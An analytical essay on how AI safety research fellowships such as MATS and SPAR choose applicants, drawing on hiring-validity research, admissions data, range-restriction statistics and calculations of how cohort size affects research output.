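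AI safety may be one of the exceptions. Its researchers study systems that developers keep replacing, so a method for testing or interpreting this year's models may not work on next year's. A fellow who spends three years perfecting such a method could publish many papers that nobody uses. In machine learning the citation disadvantage took more than three years to appear, while learning new methods takes time straight away. A programme that judges its fellows after two years could therefore notice the time fellows lost by changing direction and miss the benefit.

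This is not a reason for fellows to chase whatever is popular, because citations at the leading conferences partly reflect fashion, and a neglected safety problem may need someone who will work on it for a decade. Bao and colleagues also count researchers as having moved away if they apply deep learning to a problem they used to study with other methods. Some of the researchers who adapted may therefore have been very persistent about the problem and flexible only about the method, a combination that seems well suited to AI safety.

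### Judging an applicant's persistence

A programme has little reason to give applicants the grit questionnaire. Applicants can exaggerate on it as easily as on other personality questionnaires. Its statements about changing interests could also lower good applicants' scores, because many people come to AI safety from another field, such as physics, and would have to report that their interests had changed. In Grohman and colleagues' third group, students with more consistent interests tended to be less open (a correlation of -0.21), and openness predicted creativity in all three groups.

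What applicants have done is probably a better guide. Lechner and colleagues describe a study in which raters judged new teachers' grit from their résumés. Those rated higher were more likely to stay for the whole school year and to teach effectively, while university entrance scores and grades predicted neither. Nobody seems to have tried this with researchers. Like a publication record, a résumé partly reflects the opportunities a person has had.

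Referees can describe how an applicant behaved when a project got stuck. The most useful details are what the applicant tried, whether they asked for help, and what made them continue or stop. A researcher who dropped an experiment after finding a fatal flaw and tested the same idea another way has shown better judgement than one who spent another six months on the flawed experiment, though a grit questionnaire could score the second researcher higher.

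## Choosing tests, work samples, interviews and references

General traits such as intelligence, conscientiousness and grit predict research output only weakly. In ordinary hiring, employers choose better when they ask applicants to do part of the job, or to describe how they have done similar work before. It is harder to tell whether this also works for research fellowships, because even MATS, which has the most detailed admissions data of any AI safety programme, has mentor ratings only for the people it admitted.

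### What predicts performance in ordinary jobs

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review of decades of hiring research became the standard guide to selection methods. It put three methods close together at the top: work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the actual job; structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a fixed standard; and tests of general mental ability. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues compare the 1998 figures with lower ones they had published a year earlier.

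| Method | Predictive validity, 1998 | Revised validity | Revised validity in an unfavourable setting (10th percentile) | Black–White gap in scores (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Scored life history | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
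| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 | -0.07 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | -0.01 | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | -0.07 | 0.49 |

(A scored life history is a questionnaire about past experience that gives each answer a weight according to how well it predicted performance among earlier employees.)

The top four methods are all specific to the job. Interviews work about twice as well when they are structured, but the validity of structured interviews ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. A programme that only asks its questions in a fixed order may be near the bottom of that range. Sackett and colleagues recommend working out what the job involves and asking about past behaviour in similar situations. A fellowship could ask every applicant about a time when an experiment gave a result they didn't believe.

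These figures concern overall performance in ordinary jobs, not research output. Work samples and job-knowledge tests also suit applicants who already have the relevant skills. If MATS used a test full of machine-learning terms, it would reject some good newcomers because they didn't yet know material the programme would teach them.

### Why the older figures were higher

Most of the drop comes from a dispute about how to correct for range restriction. Few hiring studies record how much scores varied among all applicants. Earlier reviewers took the typical value of u (the spread of scores after selection divided by the spread before) from the studies that did, and applied it to the rest. Sackett and colleagues object that those studies tested applicants and then followed those hired, whereas about 80% of studies tested existing employees. If the employer hadn't used the test to hire them,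 their scores probably varied nearly as much as applicants' scores. An observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.35 after correction if u is 0.7, but only 0.28 if u is 0.9.

In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (2023), Oh, Mendoza and Le reply that u averages around 0.7 for ability tests, and that nobody has shown that studies of existing staff suffer less from range restriction. They argue that assuming no restriction because the data are missing is worse than making a reasonable estimate. Kulikowski adds in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (2023) that employers who don't use tests still select for ability through degrees and interviews. He also objects that the new figures mix simple jobs with complex ones, where ability matters more. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett's group answers that they favour correction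 whenever the necessary information exists, and that the situations their critics describe are uncommon.

Newer data support the lower figures for ability tests. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a corrected validity of 0.22. In *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) suggest that validity has declined because more people now have degrees, so the applicants for any one job differ less in ability than they used to, leaving less for a test to detect. Fellowship applicants are an extreme case, since most have already done well at university.

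Work samples and structured interviews predict performance at least as well as ability tests on both the old and the new figures, so a programme doesn't need to settle the dispute. But ability tests are cheap, and Kulikowski points out that a small employer can buy a good one today, whereas a good interview takes time to design and skilled people to run. MATS now gives applicants a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend for a modest amount of information.

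### How selection methods affect diversity

The last column of the table matters most to a programme that admits few people. Suppose a programme uses only one test and admits 10% of White applicants. If Black applicants average 0.79 SD lower on the test, as they do on American ability tests, about 2% of them will get in. If the gap is 0.23 SD, as it is for structured interviews, between 6% and 7% will. Replacing an ability test with a work sample would help only a little, because work samples have a gap of 0.67 SD. These gaps come from the United States and could be quite different among a fellowship's international applicants.

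With the newer, lower validity estimates, leaving out ability tests reduces validity less. Removing the ability test from a set of six selection methods cut the set's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the older estimates, but cuts it only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the newer ones. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, by Berry, Lievens and colleagues, concludes that leaving out ability tests generally reduces validity little or not at all and makes admission rates substantially more equal across groups. But an employer who wants every group's rate to be at least 80% of the highest still has to give up some validity. Kulikowski argues instead that tests make selection fairer, because interviewers can favour confident people or those who resemble themselves, while a standard test treats equal answers equally. Structured scoring of interviews reduces this bias but doesn't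 remove it.

### How MATS chose its fellows for summer 2026

An unsigned analysis from May 2026 examined how well MATS's admissions process had worked over five cohorts (MATS, 2026). Several of its summaries do not match its tables, so it is better to rely on the tables.

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. In the first stage they described their background and motivation and chose a research track, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. In the second stage a language model scored the remaining applications against written criteria. For empirical research, which is the largest track, the formula was:

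score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

technical skills = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Mathematics therefore made up 7% of the total. The research score also depended on how close the applicant's experience was to the work they were applying for. Directly relevant experience counted in full, adjacent experience at 85% and distant experience at 60%, so a physicist with excellent research skills could score lower than a mediocre researcher who already worked on language models.

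Roughly the top 600 went on to the third stage, and some others got there by special routes. They applied to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors reviewed the applications, often held interviews or set further tests, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted another 63 people.

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* mostly evaluates the scores by their AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The overall score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whether any stream would rank an applicant. But this is partly circular, because applicants with low scores rarely reached the mentors. Among those who reached them, the AUC was 0.68.

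New weights fitted to the mentors' choices would have raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71 in the comparison sample, a difference that could be chance. Mentors in the interpretability stream gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while those working on oversight and control of AI systems preferred software engineering and soft skills. A programme would probably gain more from showing mentors the separate scores than from refining the formula.

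The analysis also recommends rejecting anyone who scores below the 30th or 40th percentile in the third stage, on the grounds that mentors almost never rank such people. But the data in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* show that mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the second tenth and 30% of the third. A cut-off at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 people mentors ranked, about a quarter.

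### A coding test that predicted admission but not performance

For years MATS gave applicants a standard test from the company CodeSignal. The test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them, which MATS calls the CodeSignal paradox. Mentors rated each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The table combines results for three cohorts from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* with results from its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which used several parts of the application together.

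| Cohort | AUC of the coding test for admission | Correlation of the coding test with mentor evaluation | Variance in mentor evaluation explained by several application features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 (499 applicants) | -0.11 (57 fellows) | 8% (57 fellows) |
| Eighth | 0.70 (894 applicants) | -0.18 (70 fellows) | 34% (67 fellows) |
| Ninth | 0.78 (924 applicants) | 0.02 (71 fellows) | 26% (55 fellows) |

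The analysis concludes that MATS should drop the coding test or give it less weight. It also reports that application features explain at most about 25% of the variance in mentor evaluations, although two of the three figures in its table are higher.

Even those two figures are too high, because a model with many features fits a small group partly by chance. The models for the eighth and ninth cohorts seem to have used about nine features each, and nine features of pure noise would explain around 15% of the variance in groups of this size. The usual adjustment lowers the two figures to about 24% and 12%, and the seventh cohort's figure to zero.

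Mentor evaluations are also a rough measure. The four ratings mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors form one general impression and repeat it. One mentor's 7 may also be another's 8, and even a perfect measure of an applicant's ability couldn't predict that difference. Some of the unexplained variance therefore comes from how generously mentors rate rather than from the applicants.

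### Why a useful test can look useless

The correlations with mentor evaluation cover only people who got in, and MATS chose them on several qualities at once. Selection of this kind can hide a useful test completely. Suppose that a test correlates at 0.3 with later performance, that a second, unrelated quality correlates at 0.5, and that a programme admits the top 8% on the sum of the two. The test's correlation with performance among those admitted is

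(r − k × a × b) / √((1 − k × a²) × (1 − k × b²)).

Here r is the test's correlation with performance among all applicants (0.3), a is its correlation with the sum (0.71), and b is the sum's correlation with performance (0.57). k is the share of the sum's variance that selection removes, which is 84% when a programme admits the top 8%. The numerator is 0.30 − 0.34 = −0.04 and the denominator is 0.65, so the correlation among those admitted is about −0.06.

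The second quality's correlation with performance also falls, from 0.5 to 0.25, because among those admitted a low score on one usually comes with a high score on the other. The test is still useful, because people admitted on the sum of the two scores will perform 1.05 SD better than the average applicant, while people admitted on the second quality alone would perform 0.93 SD better.

There are signs that this happened at MATS. In the eighth cohort, fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for knowledge of AI safety and for commitment to the mission (both correlations were -0.33), while the correlation with research execution was only -0.08. MATS probably admitted some excellent programmers who were new to the subject, along with weaker programmers who knew it well, since learning to code presumably doesn't make people care less about AI safety. These two ratings also make up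 half of the average mentor evaluation, so they lower the coding test's correlation with that average.

But the example exaggerates the problem for MATS. The test in the example would predict admission with an AUC of 0.88, while the MATS coding test had an AUC of only 0.70 to 0.78. Giving the example's test half as much weight as the second quality produces an AUC of 0.75, which is within that range. In that case, a test with a true correlation of 0.3 would show a correlation of about 0.10 among fellows, and a useless test would show about -0.20. The average correlation over the three MATS cohorts is -0.09, and the true value for such fellows could plausibly be anywhere from -0.24 to 0.06. This suggests that the coding test correlates with performance at about 0.1 among all applicants. If the other qualities correlate with performance at less than 0.5, the estimate for the coding test is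 lower.

With a correlation that low, a programme that gave the coding test half weight would choose fellows about as good as one that ignored it. So the advice to rely less on the test is reasonable, though the argument for it is faulty. The data would have looked similar if the test had been somewhat useful and MATS had given it too much weight.

Two smaller comparisons are slightly more favourable to the test. One stream, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, set a five-hour research-engineering task that MATS hadn't designed. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, among 87 applicants, scores on that task correlated at 0.15 with the coding test and 0.05 with the overall score. With so few applicants, all of whom had already passed several rounds, either correlation could be due to chance.

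MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 applicants who reached the third stage because of high coding scores. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who came through the normal route. However, the applicants with high coding scores had an average overall score of 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone at that stage, while the 14 lowest scorers averaged 0.06. Mentors ranked 19% of everyone at that stage, which isn't clearly different from 5 in 14.

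MATS has kept a technical test but changed it. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an account by someone admitted for autumn 2026, describes a 90-minute task about evaluating the output of language models, with an AI assistant available. It reports that the applicant scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the range, and still got an offer from one of their preferred streams. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS tells applicants to expect a coding assessment of three to five hours. If 600 people took it, they would spend about 2,400 hours on it, more than a year of full-time work, which is a lot to ask for a test that may add almost nothing.

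### The same mistake at a student group

The effective altruism group at Yale University reached a similar conclusion about the interviews for its introductory fellowship, in which students met to discuss the movement's ideas. Interviewers scored applicants from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the group admitted the 15 or so with the highest totals each time. The organisers later ranked each cohort's fellows by how involved they had become, from dropping out to leading the group. In four cohorts from 2019 and 2020, the correlations between interview score and involvement were -0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and -0.07. The organisers decided to admit everyone above a basic standard, as space allowed.

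Critics replied that the group had looked only at people with high scores. They compared this with professional basketball, where height hardly predicts players' pay, although teams are right to prefer tall people. The organisers answered that in some cohorts they had admitted most interviewees, so the range of scores wasn't very restricted.

Yale chose fellows on the interview score alone, so selection would have weakened a real correlation but not reversed it. If the true correlation was 0.3, it would have fallen to about 0.21 when the group admitted 15 of 22 people, and to 0.17 when it admitted 15 of 40. But with only about 60 fellows, the average of the four results is compatible with a correlation anywhere from about -0.33 to 0.24, so the interviews may have been useless or about as good as a typical selection method.

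The group's decision may still have been right. Interviews took up the organisers' time, and a discussion group needs few extra resources to add members. But a research fellowship has few mentors and must turn most people away, so it needs a way to choose even when its evidence is weak.

### Testing research taste

"Research taste" is the ability to recognise which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS staff considered it perhaps the most essential skill for technical researchers and the hardest to find. For summer 2026, many MATS streams gave applicants a test in which they assessed a fictional research situation. In the autumn version, applicants proposed explanations and prioritised follow-up experiments.

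MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the summer test. Mentors ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations on it, 28% of those who met them, 21% of those who came near and 12% of those who fell below. The test predicted whether mentors ranked someone with an AUC of 0.63, about the same as the overall application score in the same group (0.62).

The two scores had almost no correlation (0.03), so they seem to measure different things, and using both should work better than using either alone. Adding the first half of the test to the application score raised the AUC by about 0.05, though the gain could be chance. Mentors may also have seen the test results before they ranked anyone, and if they used those results to choose, the test would predict their choices partly for that reason. MATS will learn more when it can compare the results with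 how these fellows performed.

### References and earlier papers

References from AI safety organisations had the strongest link with admission. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that in summer 2026, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with such a reference and 7.2% of those without one. The reference may give mentors useful information, or it may only show that the applicant already knows people in the field.

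The evidence on performance is much weaker. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares mentors' ratings of fellows in the ninth cohort. The 32 fellows with a reference from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, and the 54 without one averaged 7.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing whether a fellow had such a reference also didn't improve predictions beyond the central reviewers' scores. Fellows with a reference from an AI or machine-learning academic did worse than the rest (7.18 compared with 7.67), even though mentors had been more likely to rank such applicants in summer 2026. With so many types of referee to compare, one gap of this size isn't surprising.

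These comparisons cover only who the referee is and leave out the content of the reference. The people MATS interviewed cared most about having worked with a candidate themselves, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted standard evaluations from mentors who could compare a candidate with many others. But even an excellent applicant can't get such a reference if their country has no AI safety researchers.

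Besides asking about particular events, a programme can make ordinary references more informative by asking every referee how many people at this career stage they have supervised and where the applicant ranks among them. A professor who ranks the applicant fourth among the 30 students they have supervised tells the programme more than one who calls the applicant brilliant.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that, in the eighth and ninth cohorts, the central reviewers' score for publication record contributed more than any other feature to predicting whether a fellow would publish. The models had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts. But MATS tested each model on the same people it had used to build it, only 21 in one cohort, so the models would do worse with new applicants. Some of the link between earlier and later publications may also come from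 papers already under way when the fellow applied.

### Applicants who use AI

The research-taste test had a serious weakness. MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools on it, and their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 average for people who exceeded expectations. Mentors ranked only three of the 24. Anyone who misused AI the same way undetected would probably have ended up in the top group.

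AI-written text was far more common in the applications themselves. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection program flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). On one question that nearly everyone answered, mentors ranked 5.1% of the people with flagged answers and 9.7% of those with unflagged ones. The detector makes mistakes, especially with people who aren't native English speakers and use AI to correct their grammar, so a programme shouldn't reject anyone solely because of a flag.

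Human readers may also be too suspicious of AI-written text. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in screening applicants for teaching jobs. About 60% of applicants relied on AI-written text, and human screeners marked them down more than the model did. Leaving the whole screening to the model increased hiring success by about 11 percentage points, or 73%. When people used the model only as an assistant, they often overrode it and did no better than before. The experiment gives some support to MATS's use of a language model for the first round, though it studied hiring for teaching rather than research.

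Clear rules on AI use would at least treat applicants equally. OHSU's *Crafting an Authentic Application*, written for university applicants, allows AI for brainstorming, outlines and grammar, but not for main ideas or whole essays. Only honest applicants will follow such a rule, so a programme can't rely on it for anything that strongly affects who gets in.

It is probably better to let all applicants use AI in work samples and test what they add to it. Hiring managers told MATS that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it. A programme could give applicants an AI-written experiment with several hidden flaws, ask what they would trust and what they would run next, then discuss their answers live. Staff should first try the task on the best available models. If a model finds all the flaws without help, the task needs to be harder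 or the live discussion needs to count for more.

### A sequence of steps

A sensible process starts with steps that take applicants little time and saves the time-consuming ones for people with a real chance of getting in. One applicant admitted to MATS for autumn 2026 spent 35 to 40 hours on the process, including 20 to 25 on written answers for nine streams. Most people who do this work are rejected. The numbers below assume 2,000 applicants for 120 places and are judgements, not study results.

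| Step | People | What they do | Sign that the step is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short application | 2,000 | Spend an hour or two describing their background and one project in detail | Staff reread 50 random rejections and would have kept more than two or three |
| Research work sample | 600 | Spend 90 minutes on a task close to the research, with AI allowed | An AI model alone beats most applicants, or most applicants get nearly full marks |
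| Structured references | 300 | Referees answer the same questions about specific events | Nearly every referee gives the highest rating |
| Structured interview | 240 | Discuss the work sample and past projects with two interviewers who score separately | The two interviewers often disagree about who is in the top half |
| Mentors' choice | 240 | Mentors see the separate scores and rank the people they want | Fellows chosen over higher scorers do worse than those higher scorers who also got in |

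The work sample and the interview should carry the most weight, since both resemble the job and the interview also shows whether applicants understand their own answers. Staff should set the weights before they see applicants' names. A programme that wants able newcomers can give them a page of background before the work sample. It shouldn't multiply their research score by 0.6 because they come from another field.

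None of these signs shows whether a step predicts good research. Checking that requires the rejected applicants' scores from every stage. Oh and colleagues note that the usual formulas for range restriction don't directly apply when applicants are selected in several stages. A programme that keeps only its fellows' scores may therefore be unable to correct for the missing ones later.

New tests are easier to evaluate. Before using one to select anyone, a programme can give it to all its finalists and hide the results from everyone who chooses or rates fellows. The scores then can't influence who gets in or how mentors see the fellows, although selection on related qualities will still slightly weaken the correlation between scores and later performance. To have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, the programme needs about 190 fellows, or roughly two cohorts the size of MATS's.

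Mentors' average ratings of fellows are a poor way to judge the selection process. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for four successive cohorts, and concludes that changing the selection process made no visible difference. The highest average came in the ninth cohort, the first with some central review, but the questionnaires also changed. If mentors judge each fellow against others they have recently supervised, the average will stay near 7 however much the fellows improve. Ratings from outsiders who read work from several cohorts, without knowing which cohort produced it, would be more informative.

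## Deciding how many applicants to admit

Doubling the size of a cohort lowers its average quality less than most people expect, because programmes can't predict very well who will do the best research. With a reasonably good selection process, the second 120 people admitted would produce about 80% as much as the first 120. Whether a programme should admit them depends mainly on whether anyone can supervise them and whether they can find work afterwards.

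### The first 120 and the next 120

Suppose that 2,200 people apply, about as many as applied to MATS for summer 2026, and that the programme gives each of them a single score. The later research of those it admits will then be better than the average applicant's by

r × z̄

standard deviations. Here r is the predictive validity of the score, and z̄ is the average score of the people admitted, in SDs above the average applicant. If scores follow a bell curve and the programme admits the top fraction p, z̄ is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by p.

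With 120 places, p is 0.0545 and the cut-off is 1.60 SD above average. The height of the curve there is 0.1105, so z̄ is 0.1105 / 0.0545 = 2.03. At a validity of 0.3, the fellows' research will average 0.61 SD above the pool. The top 240 applicants have an average score of 1.71, so the second 120 must average 1.40, and their research will average 0.42 SD above the pool.

These figures understate what the best people contribute, because output is so unequal. If output is lognormal and its logarithm has an SD of 1, the top 1% of applicants each produce at least ten times as much as the person in the middle. The average output of those admitted, divided by the average output of all applicants, is then

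Φ(r × s − c) / p.

Here s is the SD of the logarithm of output, c is the cut-off, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. For the first 120 applicants, the formula gives 0.0964 / 0.0545 = 1.77, so they produce 77% more than the average applicant. For all 240, it gives 1.61. The second 120 therefore average 1.46 times the average applicant's output, or 82% as much as the first 120.

| Predictive validity | Quality of the first 120 (SD above the pool) | Quality of the next 120 (SD above the pool) | Output per person of the next 120, compared with the first | Share of the true top 1% among the first 120 | Share of the true top 1% among all 240 |
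|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 94% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 88% | 14% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 82% | 20% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 72% | 38% | 55% |

The true top 1% are the 22 applicants who would go on to produce the most. At a validity of 0.3, the programme admits four or five of them.

### What would change the result

More unequal output makes the first group somewhat more valuable relative to the next. If the top fifth of applicants did 80% of the work, the next 120 would still produce 72% as much per person as the first group. If the logarithm of output had an SD of 2, so that the top 1% did 37% of the work, the figure would be 67%. The formula depends on validity and inequality only through their product, so even great inequality matters little when prediction is poor.

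The calculation assumes that extra fellows don't make the others less productive, and that the programme raises everyone's output by the same percentage. The second assumption is doubtful. The strongest applicants might have found another way into the field, in which case a place would make more difference to someone lower on the list. Or they might gain the most from a good mentor, which would favour a smaller cohort.

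A programme that wants more of the very best people can also look for more applicants or choose better among those it has. With a validity of 0.3 and 120 places, it would admit 4.4 of the top people on average. That number would rise to 5.3 with twice as many applicants of the same quality, to 7.2 with twice as many places, and to 8.4 with a validity of 0.5. MATS concluded from its admissions data that the applicant pool limits the quality of its fellows more than the scoring does. That may be true of small changes to the scoring formula, but a substantial improvement in prediction would help more than a much larger pool.

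### A high bar or wide entry

People who favour a high bar argue that a few exceptional researchers do most of the important work, so a programme should search widely for them and turn down nearly everyone else. Weaker fellows take up senior researchers' time and may also make the fellowship less useful as a signal to employers, who rely on it because a bad hire would do them serious harm.

People who favour wide entry reply that nobody can identify exceptional researchers from their applications. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, notes that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, although even the best selection methods predict performance only moderately well. Staff who face thousands of applications also have little time for each. Zurek concludes that programmes probably lose many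 promising people for fairly random reasons.

The calculation mostly supports wide entry. Even if only the top 1% mattered, the second 120 applicants would include 62% as many of them as the first 120 at a validity of 0.3, and 44% as many at 0.5. So even if a few people do most of the work, a high bar is justified only if the programme can recognise them, or if the others do harm or get in the way.

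Kairos runs several training programmes, including SPAR, which offers remote, part-time research projects with a mentor. Kairos (2026) reports that SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to admit well over 500 people. Kairos is therefore admitting many people, as the second side recommends, although it shares the first side's assumption that returns to talent are very unequal. Because of that assumption, it gives the most attention to roughly the top tenth of SPAR's participants once it has seen their work.

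Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote in a discussion of his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage that summer. He would bet that SPAR's participants have significantly less research impact on average than MATS fellows, though he says there may be plenty of confounders. For example, MATS fellows work full time and receive a stipend, so even a large gap wouldn't show how much selection contributed. SPAR also had about three times as many participants as MATS at the time, so it could have had more total impact even if its average was lower.

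An acceptance rate is a poor measure of a program's admission standard. If 2,000 people with no chance of admission also applied, the rate would fall by almost half, but the same people would get in. SPAR's acceptance rate is now a little over 8%, not far above MATS's offer rate of 5.7% in summer 2026. Kairos says that many of its new applications are of lower quality, although the number of good ones has also grown.

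More applicants can make a cohort worse if some of them learn to look better than they are. Doubling the pool from 2,200 to 4,400 would raise the average quality of 120 fellows from 0.61 to 0.69 SD if the validity stayed at 0.3. But if these applicants lowered the validity to 0.2, the average would fall to 0.46 SD.

One of Kidd's critics wrote that the median MATS participant had become worse over several cohorts, and that half of participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disputed this and said that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen. MATS's later analysis found that average mentor ratings had barely changed over four cohorts, which supports neither claim. Kidd also pointed out that more mentors now care mainly about the ability to carry out research, while the critic gives little weight to extra machine-learning skill and wants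 people who understand the risks well. A programme has to decide which of these abilities matters more to it before it can say whether its bar has risen.

### Mentors, money and jobs

If doubling the cohort changed nothing else, total output would rise by 82%. That gain would disappear only if everyone's output fell by 45%, for instance because mentors had half as much time for each fellow. MATS has grown without assigning more fellows to each mentor. It now describes a typical cohort as about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, which is more mentors per fellow than in summer 2025.

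MATS doesn't seem to lack volunteer mentors either. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, so any shortage is of mentors who meet its standard. It could also have admitted more fellows its mentors wanted, since mentors had ranked all 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list. By the same calculation as before, the 60 people just below a cut-off of 120 would produce about 85% as much per person as those above it.

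Money probably isn't the main obstacle for the largest programmes. According to Kidd, each additional MATS fellow costs $40,800, so another 120 would cost about $4.9 million. When it gave this figure, MATS said it was well funded but wanted money to expand, and it has since moved from two fellowships a year to three. Kairos has raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Grantmakers are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year that would otherwise usually go unspent. Smaller programmes may therefore still struggle to get funding.

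The most serious limit seems to be the shortage of senior people to supervise new researchers after the fellowship. People MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the guidance falls, even when money is available. They also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

Job advertisements also suggest that few roles are open to people early in their careers. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations in June, and only about four (6%) were for such people. But it covered only organisations whose vacancies a program could read, counted the large AI companies separately, and missed jobs that organisations fill through personal contacts. Kidd says that 80% of people who took part in MATS before 2025 work on AI safety, but it is less clear that the 2,000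 or more people finishing fellowships in 2026 will find work in the field.

Enlarging the cohort adds much less output if the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose there are 120 research jobs, and employers' assessments during the fellowship correlate at 0.5 with fellows' later output. Training 240 people and letting employers choose the best half would raise the output from those jobs by about 24%, not 82%. The other 120 people would have spent months preparing for jobs they couldn't get, though some might use what they learned elsewhere.

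Zurek reports, from research not yet published, that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Leaving a place empty because an applicant scored slightly below the usual standard is probably a mistake. At a validity of 0.3, the applicant ranked 240th would still be expected to produce about 78% as much as the average applicant in the top 120. Leaving places empty might make sense if the remaining applicants lacked basic skills or no mentor could use them.

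### Harm from weak work

A weak researcher can do more harm than good, because other people have to read and check the work, and an ineffective safety method could give a developer false confidence. One reader of Kidd's essay argued that it is very hard to keep newcomers on the right problems because they drift towards easier but useless ones. The reader thought MATS had drifted the same way by replacing mentors who worked on the hard parts of alignment. If so, MATS should choose different mentors, since a smaller cohort with the same mentors would only do less of the same work.

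Kidd doesn't find the worry about dilution convincing. He argues that standards for grants and later programmes can stay high even if many weak people enter the field, and that more researchers would probably achieve more in total even if the average fell. The critic of MATS's fellows replied that people who don't get the money or status they think they deserve will work against those standards and make every way of judging people less reliable. Kidd said he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants. The critic's argument is mainly a reason to be careful about whom a programme encourages to apply, because once people have applied, a higher bar disappoints more of them.

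Rejected applicants also lose the time they spent applying. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes one applicant who spent 22 hours on a MATS application and didn't get in. If 2,200 applicants averaged ten hours each, the total would be about 180 hours per fellow admitted.

### Researchers and people for other roles

Research fellowships may be the wrong programmes to expand. Critics argued in 2025 that the field's training programmes produce too many researchers and too few managers, policy specialists, communicators and founders. Because research fellowships are the main way into the field, people who want to do other work apply to them too. Those who are admitted gain contacts and a reputation for caring about the problem, and organisations later hire them to run projects or talk to politicians. These jobs then go to people chosen for their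 research skill, while someone who is good at research but outstanding at policy may never get in.

The table shows how large this loss could be. If a programme's research score correlates at 0.3 with management ability, its first 120 fellows will include only about a fifth of the 1% of applicants with the most management ability.

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, an AI safety hub that runs the Astra Fellowship, called such generalists the field's binding constraint. They estimated that about seven programmes for other roles would train 300 people that year, while 2,000 or more would finish research fellowships. Organisations told them that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the core requirements. They also thought that additional researchers now bring smaller returns,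 especially outside the top 10%. This weakens the case for wide entry less than it may seem to, because an admissions committee can't tell which applicants are in the top 10%.

Kairos and Constellation were announcing a new programme for generalists when they wrote this, and Coefficient Giving was recruiting grantmakers when it described the shortage of them, so none of the three had much reason to play down their own difficulties. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, goes further and argues that many people who only just get hired for technical or policy work at larger organisations would do more good by building up the field. It relies on surveys and conversations, as well as the argument that one person can bring in several others. But bringing them in achieves little if they can't find supervisors.

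The best objection is that technical knowledge is harder to teach than management. One experienced hiring manager said they would choose a former research fellow over an outside manager with a business degree, because they could train the researcher to manage people but couldn't teach the manager enough technical knowledge to set priorities. The objection applies to people who lead research teams, but less to people who run events or recruit staff, who don't need to do a research fellowship first.

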